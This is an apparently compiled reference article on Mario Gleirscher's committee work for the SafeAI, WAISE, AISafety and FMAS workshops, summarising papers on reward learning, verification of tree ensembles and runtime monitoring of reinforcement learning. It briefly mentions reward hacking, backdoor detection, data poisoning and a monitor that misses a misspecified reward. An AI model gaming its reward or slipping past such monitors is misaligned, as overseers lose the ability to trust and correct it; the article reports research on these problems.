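# Mario Gleirscher's work on AI safety and formal methods workshop committees

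## Who Mario Gleirscher is and which committees he served on

Mario Gleirscher is a computer scientist who works on formal methods and system safety, using mathematics to design machines that do not hurt people. He has worked at the Technical University of Munich, the University of York and the University of Bremen. From 2020 to 2023 he was listed as a reviewer for SafeAI, an AI safety workshop held alongside the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2023 he also helped organise the International Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems (FMAS), which covers machines and programs that make and carry out decisions without direct human control.

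An academic workshop is a small meeting, usually a day or two long and attached to a larger conference, where researchers present new and sometimes unfinished work. SafeAI and FMAS attract researchers from different fields who do not always read each other's papers, so someone who serves on both committees could carry ideas between them.

### Training and posts

Gleirscher came to computer science from engineering. The University of Sheffield's undated biography, *Dr Mario Gleirscher*, describes him as a qualified production engineer who spent several years as a consultant, method engineer and software developer. He took his master's degree and doctorate in computer science, with a minor in mathematics, at the Technical University of Munich. On the research crowdfunding site Experiment, he calls himself a mechanical engineer, probably another translation of the same German qualification.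 He describes his doctoral work there as "a formal method for safety analysis" and says he aims to develop better formal methods for safety engineers and gather better evidence about how they actually work.

Mario Gleirscher's entry in the bibliographic database csauthors.net dates his thesis, *Behavioural Safety of Technical Systems*, to 2014 and lists at least 58 papers by him between 2007 and 2025.

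In *CfP* (2018), a message sent on 24 October, Gleirscher forwarded the call for papers for the first SafeAI to a mailing list on system safety, twelve days before the submission deadline. He wrote from his Munich address and signed as a visiting researcher in York's High Integrity Systems Engineering group. According to the Sheffield biography, he was a research associate at York and had a fellowship from the German Research Foundation.

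It is less clear when he moved to Bremen, but he was there by April 2023, when the organisers sent out FMAS's *Call for Papers* (2023), and the workshop's website still listed him there for the November 2024 edition. The csauthors.net entry now lists Munich, York and Bremen as former affiliations, and his current post is unconfirmed.

### Formal methods, safety engineering and AI safety

Formal methods are mathematically precise languages and techniques for describing systems and proving or checking their properties. A researcher writes a model of the system, states a property in logic, and uses a tool to look for a proof or for a run of the model that breaks the property. In a typical example, from a paper on the FMAS 2024 programme, Yvonne Murray and colleagues checked whether the robot arm and turntable of an industrial welding system stay synchronised. They found that the two do, as long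 as the parts outside the model behave correctly. This suggested that the hardware was causing the bad welds, and recalibrating it improved them drastically. Such conditions are normal because a proof covers only the model, and somebody still has to check that the model matches the machine.

Safety engineers work out how a system could cause harm, reduce that risk and document the evidence. For a driverless train, they might ask how it could hit a person on the track, how often that would happen, and what would make it rare enough to accept. The answer may include a proof, but much of it will be test results, failure rates and arguments that a regulator can inspect. Machine learning makes this harder. EasyChair's *AISafety 2019*, the call for the first edition of SafeAI's sister workshop, says that the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering are inadequate for learning systems that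 act in the physical world with growing autonomy.

AI safety researchers study how AI systems, including very general future ones, could cause harm and how to prevent it. One of their questions is whether a system that has learned to pursue a goal will let people interrupt or correct it when doing so would interfere with the goal. These properties are called "interruptibility" and "corrigibility", and both are listed as topics in EasyChair's *SafeAI 2019*, the call that Gleirscher forwarded. Some of these researchers work on nearer-term systems. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) said in their opening slides, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, that they wanted both short-term and long-term perspectives.

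These groups have loose boundaries and can share members. Gleirscher belongs to formal methods and safety engineering by training and stated aims. In these workshops, his link to the AI safety community is through committee work.

### What a committee member does

A programme committee is the group of researchers who review the papers submitted to a conference or workshop and advise on which to accept. The work is unpaid and mostly invisible. The people in charge send each paper to a few committee members, who write comments for the authors and recommend for or against accepting it. The committee then decides, and authors revise accepted papers in response to the comments. Each paper got at least two reviews at SafeAI and at least three at FMAS in 2023. Both workshops used single-blind reviewing, in which the reviewers know who wrote the paper but the authors do not learn who reviewed it.

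Reviewers also have to judge each paper by the standards of its category. FMAS, for instance, has a category for early-stage ideas, and the organisers say on the workshop's website that these papers will not be at a disadvantage for being less developed than full-length ones.

Workshop organisers set the scope, write the call for papers, recruit the programme committee, invite speakers and arrange the venue, so they have far more say over what the workshop is about than any single reviewer does. At the end, the editors of the proceedings (the published volume of papers) gather the final versions, usually write a preface, and put their names on the volume.

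The same people often organise a workshop and edit its proceedings. The five editors of *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) are also the five organisers in that year's call. Gleirscher was an organiser of FMAS in 2023 and one of the four editors of *Proceedings Fifth International Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2023). Reviewers are listed in the preface or on the workshop's website, not on the volume's title page.

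### The record of service

The SafeAI website lists Gleirscher among 47 committee members for 2020 and 41 for 2021, and its *Committees* page for 2022 also includes him. A later, undated version of that page lists him among 53 people. The workshop's 2023 preface, *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* by Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023), thanks the same 53 people for reviewing. The 2021 preface, *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* by Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), also includes him.

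In 2020 he was also on the committee of the third Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE), which was held online as part of the safety engineering conference SAFECOMP. The announcement, *WAISE 2020*, appeared on CPS-VO, a community site for research on cyber-physical systems (machines that software controls). In it the organisers say that approaches to AI safety range from pure theory, such as moral philosophy, to pure engineering, and that combining them is essential. Their topics include safety standards and certification, which are familiar to safety engineers. They also include reward hacking, a standard concern of the AI safety community, in which a learning system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

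WAISE and SafeAI drew on many of the same people. In 2020, 13 of the 34 members of the WAISE committee, including Gleirscher, also served on SafeAI's committee, and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin helped organise both workshops. Gleirscher's two memberships that year are therefore weaker evidence of reach across communities than invitations from two unrelated workshops would be.

| Venue | Year | Role | Source |
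|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI | 2020 | Programme committee (listed at York) | SafeAI website |
| WAISE | 2020 | Programme committee (York) | CPS-VO |
| SafeAI | 2021 | Programme committee (York) | SafeAI website; Espinoza and colleagues |
| SafeAI | 2022 | Programme committee (York) | SafeAI website |
| SafeAI | 2023 | Programme committee (Bremen) | SafeAI website; Pedroza and colleagues |
| FMAS | 2023 | Organising committee (Bremen) | FMAS call for papers |
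| FMAS | 2023 | Editor of the proceedings (Bremen) | Farrell and colleagues |
| FMAS | 2024 | Programme committee and organising committee (Bremen) | FMAS website |

His service in other years is unconfirmed. The SafeAI 2019 call on EasyChair, a paper submission site, refers readers to the workshop's website for the reviewers' names. Gleirscher's October 2018 message shows that he knew about the workshop and wanted safety engineers to hear of it, but it does not show that he reviewed for it.

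His committee membership is also unconfirmed for AISafety, the sister workshop at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), in every year from 2019 to 2023. EasyChair's *AISafety 2022* names the organisers, who do not include him, and again leaves the list of reviewers to the workshop's website. *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*, by Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024), gives a full list for 2024, and he is not on it.

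Gleirscher was an organiser and editor for FMAS in 2023, and its *Call for Participation* lists him under "Chairs". It is unconfirmed whether he also reviewed papers that year, and an early version of the 2023 website listed the programme committee only as "To Be Announced". He may well have reviewed, since in 2024 he served on both the organising and programme committees, chaired a session on runtime monitoring and co-wrote one of the papers.

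It is also unconfirmed whether he did any committee work for FMAS from 2019 to 2022, or in 2025 and 2026. He published papers there in 2020 and 2021, but authors need not be committee members. He was not an editor of the 2025 volume, *Proceedings Seventh International Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, which was edited by Luckcuck, Schwammberger and Xu (2025).

### What a committee list can prove

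A name on a committee list is decent evidence that the organisers counted that person as a reviewer. The SafeAI prefaces include thanks to the people listed for reviewing the submissions, but this may not be stronger evidence, because organisers reuse the lists. For example, the 2021 preface by Espinoza and colleagues repeats all 47 names from the 2020 website and adds the eight organisers, whereas the 2021 website omits ten of those 47 people and lists four new ones.

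The affiliations in the preface are also out of date. The preface lists Stefan Kugele at the Technical University of Munich, as in 2020, while the 2021 website lists him at Ingolstadt. Most likely, somebody pasted in the previous year's list. Ten people appear in the preface but not on the website, and it is hard to know whether they reviewed anything in 2021. Gleirscher appears in both, so his committee membership that year is more certain.

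There is a similar doubt about his own affiliation. The 2022 SafeAI list places him at York, but his profile on a website shared by many computer science conferences, *Mario Gleirscher*, lists Bremen and says he registered in August 2021. The York entry may therefore be stale too. However, the profile also includes papers from 2023, so it has changed since he registered, and he could have added Bremen later. The two records don't establish when he moved, which is a reason for caution in using a committee list to date anybody's career.

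The lists also don't show how much work each member did. SafeAI 2023 had 48 submissions and 53 committee members. At the minimum of two reviews per paper, that makes 96 reviews, or slightly under two per member if the organisers divided them evenly. But one member could have written four reviews and another none, and in 2021 three reviewers from outside the committee also helped. Because reviewing is confidential, there is no public record of which papers Gleirscher read, what he said about them or whether the committee followed his advice.

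Absence from a list is even harder to interpret. Gleirscher may have declined to review for AISafety in 2024, or the organisers may never have asked him.

These entries also aren't evidence of any particular view about AI risk. The 2022 SafeAI committee included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Roman Yampolskiy of Louisville, who have both warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, alongside people from Airbus, Audi, Huawei and NVIDIA. Many of the papers at such a workshop are about topics like crash prediction for self-driving cars, and a reviewer can judge those without an opinion about superintelligence.

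## The AI safety workshops at AAAI and IJCAI

SafeAI first met in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, for one day alongside the AAAI conference. AISafety first met in Macao on 11 and 12 August that year, alongside IJCAI. Four of SafeAI's five organisers also ran AISafety, and the two calls for papers shared most of their topics.

### Founders and scope

The organisers came from several of the fields they wanted to bring together. Huáscar Espinoza worked at CEA LIST, a French public research institute, and Mauricio Castillo-Effen at the defence company Lockheed Martin. Xiaowei Huang was an academic at Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo at Valencia and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival, co-organised the first SafeAI.

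Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, helped organise AISafety from the start. John McDermid, who directed a programme at York on the safety of autonomous systems, gave an invited talk at the first AISafety, which dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* lists as "Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems". By 2021 both were organising SafeAI too, and in 2023 they sat on its steering committee.

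In the first SafeAI call, on EasyChair, the organisers asked for papers on standards and certification, the safety of human-machine interaction, and experience from cars, health care and industrial plants. They also asked about reward hacking, "scalable oversight" (how people can supervise a system whose work is too large or difficult to check in full), and artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could handle most human intellectual work. They reasoned that safety decisions involve trade-offs between ethics, liability and performance, which nobody can judge from within one discipline.

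The first programme had this breadth, with a session on "New Paradigms in AI and AGI Safety" directly before one on automated driving, according to dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019*. Another session paired a paper on requirements for machine learning, by Alec Banks and Rob Ashmore, with a survey of safety-relevant AI characteristics by Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. The workshop had 22 papers, according to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), and IBM researchers won the best paper prize for a method of detecting hidden "backdoors" in neural networks. CSER's stated aims were to embed safety in the wider field of AI and to give safety researchers somewhere to publish.

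Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind co-organised a workshop with a similar aim at the International Conference on Learning Representations that spring. Its main goals included bringing near-term and long-term safety researchers together (Krakovna, 2019, *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*). Unlike that workshop, SafeAI also sought people who certify trains and aircraft.

In October 2018, Gleirscher forwarded the SafeAI call to system safety specialists, a small but direct link between these groups. He added only a one-line note and an apology to anyone who got several copies, which suggests that he posted it elsewhere too. It is unknown whether anyone submitted a paper because of it. Some safety specialists presented in Honolulu, but they could have heard about the workshop in other ways.

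### The AI Safety Landscape

The organisers gave the second day of AISafety 2019 to a project called the AI Safety Landscape. They wanted to agree on what the field's terms mean and on a map of its subfields, needs, methods and gaps. In SafeAI's slides *AI Safety Landscape* (2020), they said they hoped the Landscape might grow into a formal "body of knowledge", the kind of reference that established engineering professions have.

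There were already at least three maps of the field to align with. The Future of Life Institute had mapped AI safety research, McDermid's York programme had a body of knowledge on assuring autonomous systems, and DeepMind had divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance.

A second meeting took place at Bloomberg's offices on 6 February 2020, the day before that year's SafeAI. One question was whether AGI belonged on the map. The argument for including it was that some AGI problems, such as getting a system to act on human values, already have counterparts in current systems. The argument against was that AGI is still hypothetical and some of its problems will only appear in more powerful systems, so engineers and regulators may have little use for them in the near term. The slides don't record a decision. A similar disagreement separates much of safety engineering from the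 AI safety community.

Participants also found that the draft categories left out policy and governance, and it was unclear whether ethics should be a separate category. They leaned towards an interactive online tool with different entry points for researchers, engineers, regulators and the public.

People from more than a dozen organisations offered to contribute. The slides list three likely main contributors: the York programme, the Johns Hopkins applied physics laboratory and DEEL, a research project on dependable machine learning. All three are closer to engineering than to research on AGI. The organisers planned to release a specification within a couple of months and to meet again at IJCAI 2020 in Japan. Neither the release nor the meeting has been confirmed, so the project is better evidence of the organisers' aims than of agreement between the fields.

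### Talks, critics and debate

The workshops' unusual session format probably did more than the call for papers to make people from different fields respond to one another. In the first AISafety call, also on EasyChair, the organisers said they wanted "much-needed debate" to keep people engaged. By 2021 SafeAI's sessions had a fixed pattern. Each author spoke for about ten minutes, then an appointed discussant criticised all the papers in the session, and finally authors, discussant and audience debated them as a group.

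At an ordinary workshop, questions come from volunteers, so a listener from another field can easily stay silent, but a discussant has to comment. In the first session of SafeAI 2023, the discussant commented on two papers about learning what people want and a third about detecting when new data have drifted from a system's training data. The authors then had to defend their work in front of each other.

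Criticism at the workshop could go badly, since every field has problems that it habitually ignores. SafeAI's organisers warned in their opening slides, *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2022), that it was "probably possible to harshly criticise any paper here today" and asked people to be constructive.

It is hard to judge how well the format worked because the prefaces don't name the discussants or report the debates. The organisers also grouped papers by topic, which works against the format because authors in the same session were more likely to agree on the basics.

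The figures below come from the prefaces by Espinoza and colleagues for 2021 and by Pedroza and colleagues for 2023 and 2024.

| Workshop | Submissions | Full papers accepted | Full-paper rate | Also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2021 | 44 | 13 | 30% | 11 posters, 1 talk |
| SafeAI 2023 | 48 | 17 | 35% | 11 posters |
| AISafety 2024 | 11 | 8 | 73% | None |

SafeAI accepted 57% of submissions in 2021 and 58% in 2023, counting both posters and talks. These rates are higher than is usual at large AI conferences, but a workshop is meant for discussing unfamiliar ideas, and a stricter committee would have left fewer of them to discuss.

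### The 2023 SafeAI programme

The fifth SafeAI workshop met in Washington on 13 and 14 February 2023, with 28 papers in nine sessions. Judging by their titles, about ten papers concerned attacks on machine learning models, such as poisoning their training data, or defences against such attacks. Four had "assurance" in the title. Only two were about learning reward functions, a central topic for the AI safety community. Much of the programme was therefore mainstream research on making machine learning robust, rather than safety engineering or long-term AI safety.

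Two of the full papers show how far apart the ends of the programme were.

#### Choosing whom to ask

A goal like "walk well" is hard to write as a formula, so developers often show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour. They usually treat the answers as if they all came from one person. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn faster by choosing whom to ask.

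They assumed that people make mistakes, mostly when two options are close in value. If R(A) and R(B) are the true scores of two options, the probability that a teacher picks A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (R(A) − R(B))))

Here β measures how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0 the teacher is guessing, and at very high β the teacher nearly always picks the better option.

Suppose A is better than B by either 1 point or 3. A teacher with β = 4 will pick A at least 98% of the time in both cases, so the system learns which option is better but very little about the size of the gap. A teacher with β = 1 will pick A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 point and 95% of the time if it is 3, so the system can learn about the size of the gap from how often this teacher mistakenly picks B.

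The system keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. For each pair of options, it calculates how wrong its estimate would be, on average, after hearing from each teacher. It asks the teacher whose answer would leave the smallest average error, updates its estimate using Bayes' theorem and moves on to the next pair. The paper includes a proof that the estimate converges on the true reward function as the number of random questions grows, as long as every β is positive and finite.

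Barnett and colleagues tested this on simulated restaurant recommendations, with 21 teachers whose β ranged from 0 to 4. They ran the experiment 100 times, with 100 questions and different true preferences each time. Their method beat always asking the most reliable teacher, choosing a teacher at random, and always choosing a teacher with β = 1. It tended to start with reliable teachers, whose answers showed which option was better, and then move to less reliable ones, whose answers showed how much better it was.

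The finding is surprising, but it depends on strong assumptions. The teachers were simulated and all had the same tastes, and the system knew each one's β in advance. Real people disagree about restaurants, and their reliability isn't known beforehand. A follow-up paper, *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), also modelled differences in expertise and in the cost of querying each teacher.

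#### Checking a classifier against tilted signs

When a car drives round a banked bend, its camera captures road signs at an angle, often in changing light. A machine learning model might misread signs that a person can still read. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations*, worked out how to check a model against such combined changes. Earlier verification methods mostly dealt with small changes to individual pixels.

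Their models were tree ensembles. A decision tree runs an input through a series of simple tests, such as whether one pixel is brighter than some threshold, and an ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. This structure makes the models easier to analyse exhaustively.

The method first rotates an image in many small steps and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. It then widens that range to allow for darker and brighter light. In the paper's example, a pixel that starts at 5 ranges from 1 to 6 during the rotation, and the lighting margin extends the range to 0 to 7. The verification tool VoTE then checks whether the model gives the same label for every combination of pixel values within the ranges. If the labels differ, VoTE can return a counterexample.

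Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani used standard sets of handwritten digits and letters instead of road signs, each with 10,000 test images. On digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, their most accurate model labelled 91.6% of the unaltered images correctly, but was both correct and stable under all the permitted changes on only 20.2%. On letters enlarged or shrunk by up to 10%, the most accurate model's score fell by the same measures from 71.6% to 0.1%, or about ten images. The models did this poorly even though rotated or rescaled images had been added to their training data.

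Some of that collapse may be due to the method, which lets each pixel vary independently of its neighbours. The ranges therefore include pictures that no real rotation would produce. A model can fail on one of those, so a failure is less informative than a pass.

The choice of model also limits what the result means for cars. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes tree ensembles as particularly effective for "non-perceptual" tasks, and reading signs is a perceptual task. But the approach has industrial roots, since John Törnblom of the aerospace company Saab helped develop it. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani aimed the work at safety-critical autonomous systems in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), and the tool has since been used to check properties of an aircraft collision avoidance system.

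Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani wanted their proofs to serve as evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They added that stability alone does not make a system safe.

#### Speakers and reviewers

The invited sessions covered the same range. Stuart Russell, Song-Chun Zhu and Mark Nitzberg held a panel on AGI and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Their panel was about systems that nobody had built yet. Martin Rothfelder of Siemens spoke about safe.trAIn, a research project on driverless regional trains, where developers have to satisfy a regulator about a particular train on a particular line. Vincent Conitzer spoke on cooperative AI, and a second panel covered Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI.

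The reviewers also came from mixed backgrounds, but not in equal numbers. Of the 53 people on the 2023 committee, 18 were affiliated with companies, including Airbus, Thales, BMW, Renault and Intel. Ganesh Pai was at NASA, and others worked at the German Aerospace Center and the Fraunhofer institutes for applied research. Russell and Yampolskiy were among the few members from the AI safety community.

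That side of the committee seems to have shrunk. The 2021 preface also listed Krakovna and Nitzberg, neither of whom is on the 2023 list, and neither Russell nor Yampolskiy reviewed for AISafety in 2024. York, by contrast, had three reviewers in 2023 and McDermid on the steering committee. Gleirscher was at York when he first joined in 2020, so he may well have been recruited through colleagues there.

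### Did the fields use each other's methods?

The papers by Barnett and colleagues and by Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani seem to have shared little besides a programme. Barnett and colleagues draw on research about alignment and human preferences, and they cite nothing on hazard analysis (the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm) or assurance cases. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani cite work on verification, robustness and safety cases, but nothing on alignment. Both papers contain mathematical guarantees, but the first has a handwritten proof about what happens after infinitely many questions, while the second has a tool that checks a finished model.

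The papers by Barnett and colleagues and by Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani were in different sessions, so the format did not require anyone to discuss them together. In a joint discussion, a safety engineer might have asked what harm could follow if the system's β values were wrong, a problem that Barnett and colleagues left to future work. An alignment researcher might have asked Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani who decides that stability is the right property to prove.

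Other papers look more like real combinations. In 2023 Felippe Schmoeller Roza and colleagues wrote about safety assurance for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. In 2021 Gavin Leech, Nandi Schoots and Joar Skalse examined the safety properties of inductive logic programming, which learns explicit logical rules from examples. The phrase "negative side effects", meaning the unintended damage a system does while pursuing its goal, appeared in titles from several years, often on papers by AI planning researchers. This suggests that some ideas from the AI safety community did spread, but more readily to other AI researchers than to the people who certify machines.

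### From 2023 to 2026

In August 2023 AISafety partly merged with Safe RL, a workshop on safe reinforcement learning. According to Safe RL's *AI Safety*, the two had a joint programme but kept their own committees, deadlines and criteria for papers. They also published a joint volume, whose 14 editors are listed in dblp's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)*.

The 2024 edition of AISafety, in Jeju, South Korea, is the last one confirmed. The organisers had added generative AI to its scope, and two of the eight papers were about detecting unusual or machine-written text. One keynote covered the certification of an AI system for aviation. No paper or talk had AGI or alignment in its title. With 11 submissions, the workshop was much smaller than SafeAI had been, although the location and competition from other workshops may partly explain this.

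AISafety is not on IJCAI's workshop lists for 2025 in Montreal or 2026 in Bremen. The last confirmed edition of SafeAI at AAAI was in 2023. AAAI had a workshop on datasets and evaluators of AI safety in 2025, but it is unconfirmed whether SafeAI also met that year.

Interest in the subject continued at the Bremen conference, which had separate workshops on safe AI agents, robust generative AI, the safety of AI-generated content and trustworthy AI. It also had a first workshop on "Safe Physical AI", which covered robots, vehicles and medical devices. Its organisers called for papers on formal verification and safe human-robot interaction, so the workshop is closer to Gleirscher's field than most of SafeAI's later programme.

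The SafeAI workshop at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), in Rio de Janeiro, almost certainly belongs to a different series from the AAAI workshop of the same name. AUAI's *Workshops* (2025) lists it as the "1st Workshop on Safe AI", organised by Mykola Pechenizkiy of Eindhoven and Stiven Schwanz Dias of the aircraft maker Embraer, neither of whom had organised the AAAI workshop. The second edition, in Amsterdam in August 2026, focused on AI agents and, according to SafeAI (2026), had no published proceedings.

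The newer series has some of the same mixture. Its 2025 SafeAI programme had a talk on safety assurance for unmanned ground vehicles shortly before a paper on decision-making with imperfect memory. Conitzer, who had spoken at the older SafeAI two years earlier, co-wrote that paper.

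## The workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems

FMAS first met in 2019, the same year as SafeAI, but it was much smaller and had a narrower subject. Its papers use formal methods to specify, model or verify autonomous systems, which are often robots or vehicles. The series home page lists collaboration between the robotics and formal methods communities as one of the workshop's aims, but does not mention the AI safety community.

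### Origins in the nuclear industry

The idea for the workshop came from conversations between Marie Farrell, Matt Luckcuck and Michael Fisher during a research project on robotics and AI in the British nuclear industry, according to the 2023 preface by Farrell and colleagues. A robot can inspect places where radiation would harm a person, but its operator first has to persuade a regulator that it is safe. The first workshop, in Porto, had five papers, and the organisers did not know whether there would be a second.

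The FMAS (2023) call for papers lists three key challenges. One is that the environment changes while the system is running, so a proof about a robot in an empty corridor may no longer hold once somebody leaves a trolley there. Another is verifying the machine's decisions, including its plans, ethical choices and the ways it reconfigures itself. The third is using the results as evidence for regulators and certification bodies.

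A paper on FMAS's 2025 programme shows one way of handling these problems, again in the nuclear industry. Diana Benjumea Hernandez, Farrell and Louise Dennis gave a small wheeled inspection robot a separate safety system that stops it when it gets too close to an obstacle. They proved that this system met its requirement, verified its connection to the rest of the robot, and tested the complete robot in simulation and in a laboratory. The safety system is far easier to verify than all of the robot's control software because it is small and has one job, and it can still stop the robot when that software makes a bad decision. But the tests did not take place in a working nuclear plant, so a regulator would probably want more evidence.

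### Papers and growth

FMAS takes four kinds of paper. Vision papers propose directions for research, and research previews, often by PhD students, describe early ideas. Both can be up to six pages long. Experience reports describe lessons from using formal methods in practice, and regular papers present completed work. These can be up to 15 pages long.

In 2023 the workshop received 11 regular papers, six research previews, five vision papers and three experience reports. Three committee members reviewed each one. Assuming no paper changed category, the committee accepted eight of the 14 long papers and seven of the 11 short ones, a slightly higher rate. Judging by the small number of experience reports, few of the researchers had practical applications to write about.

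The figures below come from the prefaces by Farrell and colleagues for 2019 and 2023, by Luckcuck and Farrell (2020) in *Proceedings Second Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, and by Luckcuck and colleagues for 2025. The 2024 papers are on the FMAS website.

| Year | Submissions | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Unconfirmed | 5 |
| 2020 | 6 | 5 |
| 2023 | 25 | 15 |
| 2024 | More than 16 | 14 |
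| 2025 | 16 | 10 |

One of the five papers in 2020 was Gleirscher's own, on a tool for deriving safety controllers from hazard analysis.

Submissions rose for three years in a row up to 2023, then fell by about a third by 2025. The committee accepted a similar share in both years, 60% in 2023 and 63% in 2025, so the programme shrank too. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledged the fall from 2024 but were encouraged by the spread of countries. Submissions came from 12 countries in 2025, compared with 11 in 2023.

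### New organisers and a journal issue

Luckcuck and Farrell ran FMAS almost alone for its first four years. By 2023 they could see that they could not keep this up as the workshop grew. Gleirscher and Maike Schwammberger, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, joined that year to share the work and "to inject some fresh perspective". According to the preface, the two supported FMAS 2023 in preparation for a bigger restructuring from 2024. The preface does not list their individual tasks, so it is hard to tell how much Gleirscher influenced the programme.

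The published volume also lists him on the programme committee, so in 2023 he was a reviewer as well as an organiser and editor.

The same four people wrote the preface to a special issue of the journal *Science of Computer Programming*, which collects work from the workshop's first five years. According to its library record, *Preface*, by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2025), dates from November 2025 and its subject is "Advances in Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems". A special issue lets workshop authors publish longer versions of their work in a journal, where more people may read it.

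In the 2024 restructuring, Luckcuck became general chair, Mengwei Xu of Newcastle chaired the programme committee, and Gleirscher was one of seven organisers. Schwammberger became joint programme chair with Xu in 2025.

It is unclear whether Gleirscher remained an organiser after 2024. The 2025 website lists him as one of ten organisers, but the preface that Luckcuck and colleagues wrote for that year's proceedings names only the other nine. In June 2026, FMAS's website still had the previous year's ten names, while the call that FMAS posted on EasyChair had a newer list without him. Most likely he stepped back after the 2024 workshop and nobody updated the website.

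### Checking a system while it learns

Judging by their titles, five of the 15 papers in 2023 were about learned components. One of them, by Jan Roßbach and Michael Leuschel, was about a classifier for train signs. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani had a paper on a similar problem at SafeAI the same year.

Another paper, *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023), was about reinforcement learning, which is difficult for formal methods because a property proved at design time may stop holding as the system learns. The paper used runtime verification, which means checking a system during operation. An engineer states a property exactly, designs a monitor to assess it, and adds a way to record what the system does without disturbing it.

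Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, used a fictional police department as their example. Every hour from midnight to six, a learning system sends a patrol car to the docks, the slums or the bus station. The system gets a reward between 0 and 3, depending on how serious a crime the patrol spots. There are 18 states (six hours times three places) and three actions in each. The monitor has a list of these states and actions but starts with no information about where crimes happen or how often a patrol overruns and misses its next shift.

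#### Has the system learned enough?

The value of a state is the total reward that the system can expect from there if it follows its current policy, or rule for choosing actions:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards from successive shifts, E means the average over chance events, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the system has data on too little of the city, estimates of these values will be poor.

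The monitor records every shift and uses the records to estimate how the city behaves. It calculates the value of each state from that estimate, then estimates two kinds of error caused by having too little data. Bias is how much too high or too low the calculated value would be on average, and the standard deviation is how much it would vary with a different sample of shifts. The property in the example is that, in every state, the bias is below 5% of the value and the standard deviation is below 2%.

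The monitor first outputs "unverified", because the formulas only work once the system has tried all 54 combinations of state and action. It then outputs "violated" until there is enough data, and "satisfied" after that. In the simulation, both errors shrank towards zero as expected. When the property first held, the real error was smaller than the bias the monitor had estimated, so the output was sound in this case.

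A related check compares the current policy with the best possible one. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the monitor finds a good candidate using 5% of the records and evaluates it on the other 95%. Using the same records for both would favour actions that had just been lucky. The monitor then calculates a range for the ratio of the current policy's value to the candidate's. In the example, the low end had to be at least 50% and the high end at least 70%, so a policy that passed was not terrible and might be nearly optimal.

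#### How long will learning take?

The monitor can also make a prediction. Suppose informants report that criminals have changed their habits, and the police want to know how soon the system can work out the new value of its existing schedule. Each time the system updates all its estimates, the size of the next change shrinks by a factor of:

1 − α × (1 − γ)

The learning rate, α, is how strongly the system reacts to new information. In the example α is 0.75 and γ is 0.5, so the factor is 0.625. The first change is at most 6, and Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho counted learning as finished when changes fell below 0.05. Reaching that threshold takes about 10.2 updates. If each hour comes up once every six shifts, that is just over 61 shifts, and the monitor's result was 62.

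In the simulation it took about 30 nights. The prediction was about five nights too high, which is better than too low. However, it is not a guaranteed upper limit, because it is based on the assumption that ten visits to every state are equivalent to ten complete updates. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho called this assumption rough and planned to improve on it.

The method also works only for systems with a finite list of states and actions. It does not yet cover deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks and typically deals with continuous quantities such as position and speed, so it can't be used for many of the robots FMAS covers. Trying every action in every state may be fine for patrol schedules but dangerous for a machine near people.

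AI safety researchers would probably ask about the reward. The police system earns points for crimes that patrols spot, but a patrol that deters crime may spot very little. A system could learn this reward perfectly and still send cars to the wrong places, and the monitor would report no problem.

### Two committees with two people in common

The FMAS programme committee had 35 members in 2023, and Pedroza and colleagues list 53 for SafeAI that year. Only Gleirscher and Colin Paterson of York are on both lists. None of SafeAI's eight organisers was on the FMAS committee. SafeAI's overlap with WAISE in 2020 was far larger.

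FMAS and SafeAI therefore drew their reviewers from almost separate groups, even though both published work on verifying machine learning. The overlap was also on the engineering side of SafeAI. Paterson had co-written a paper there that year on safety assurance for machine learning, and neither he nor Gleirscher directly links FMAS to people like Stuart Russell.

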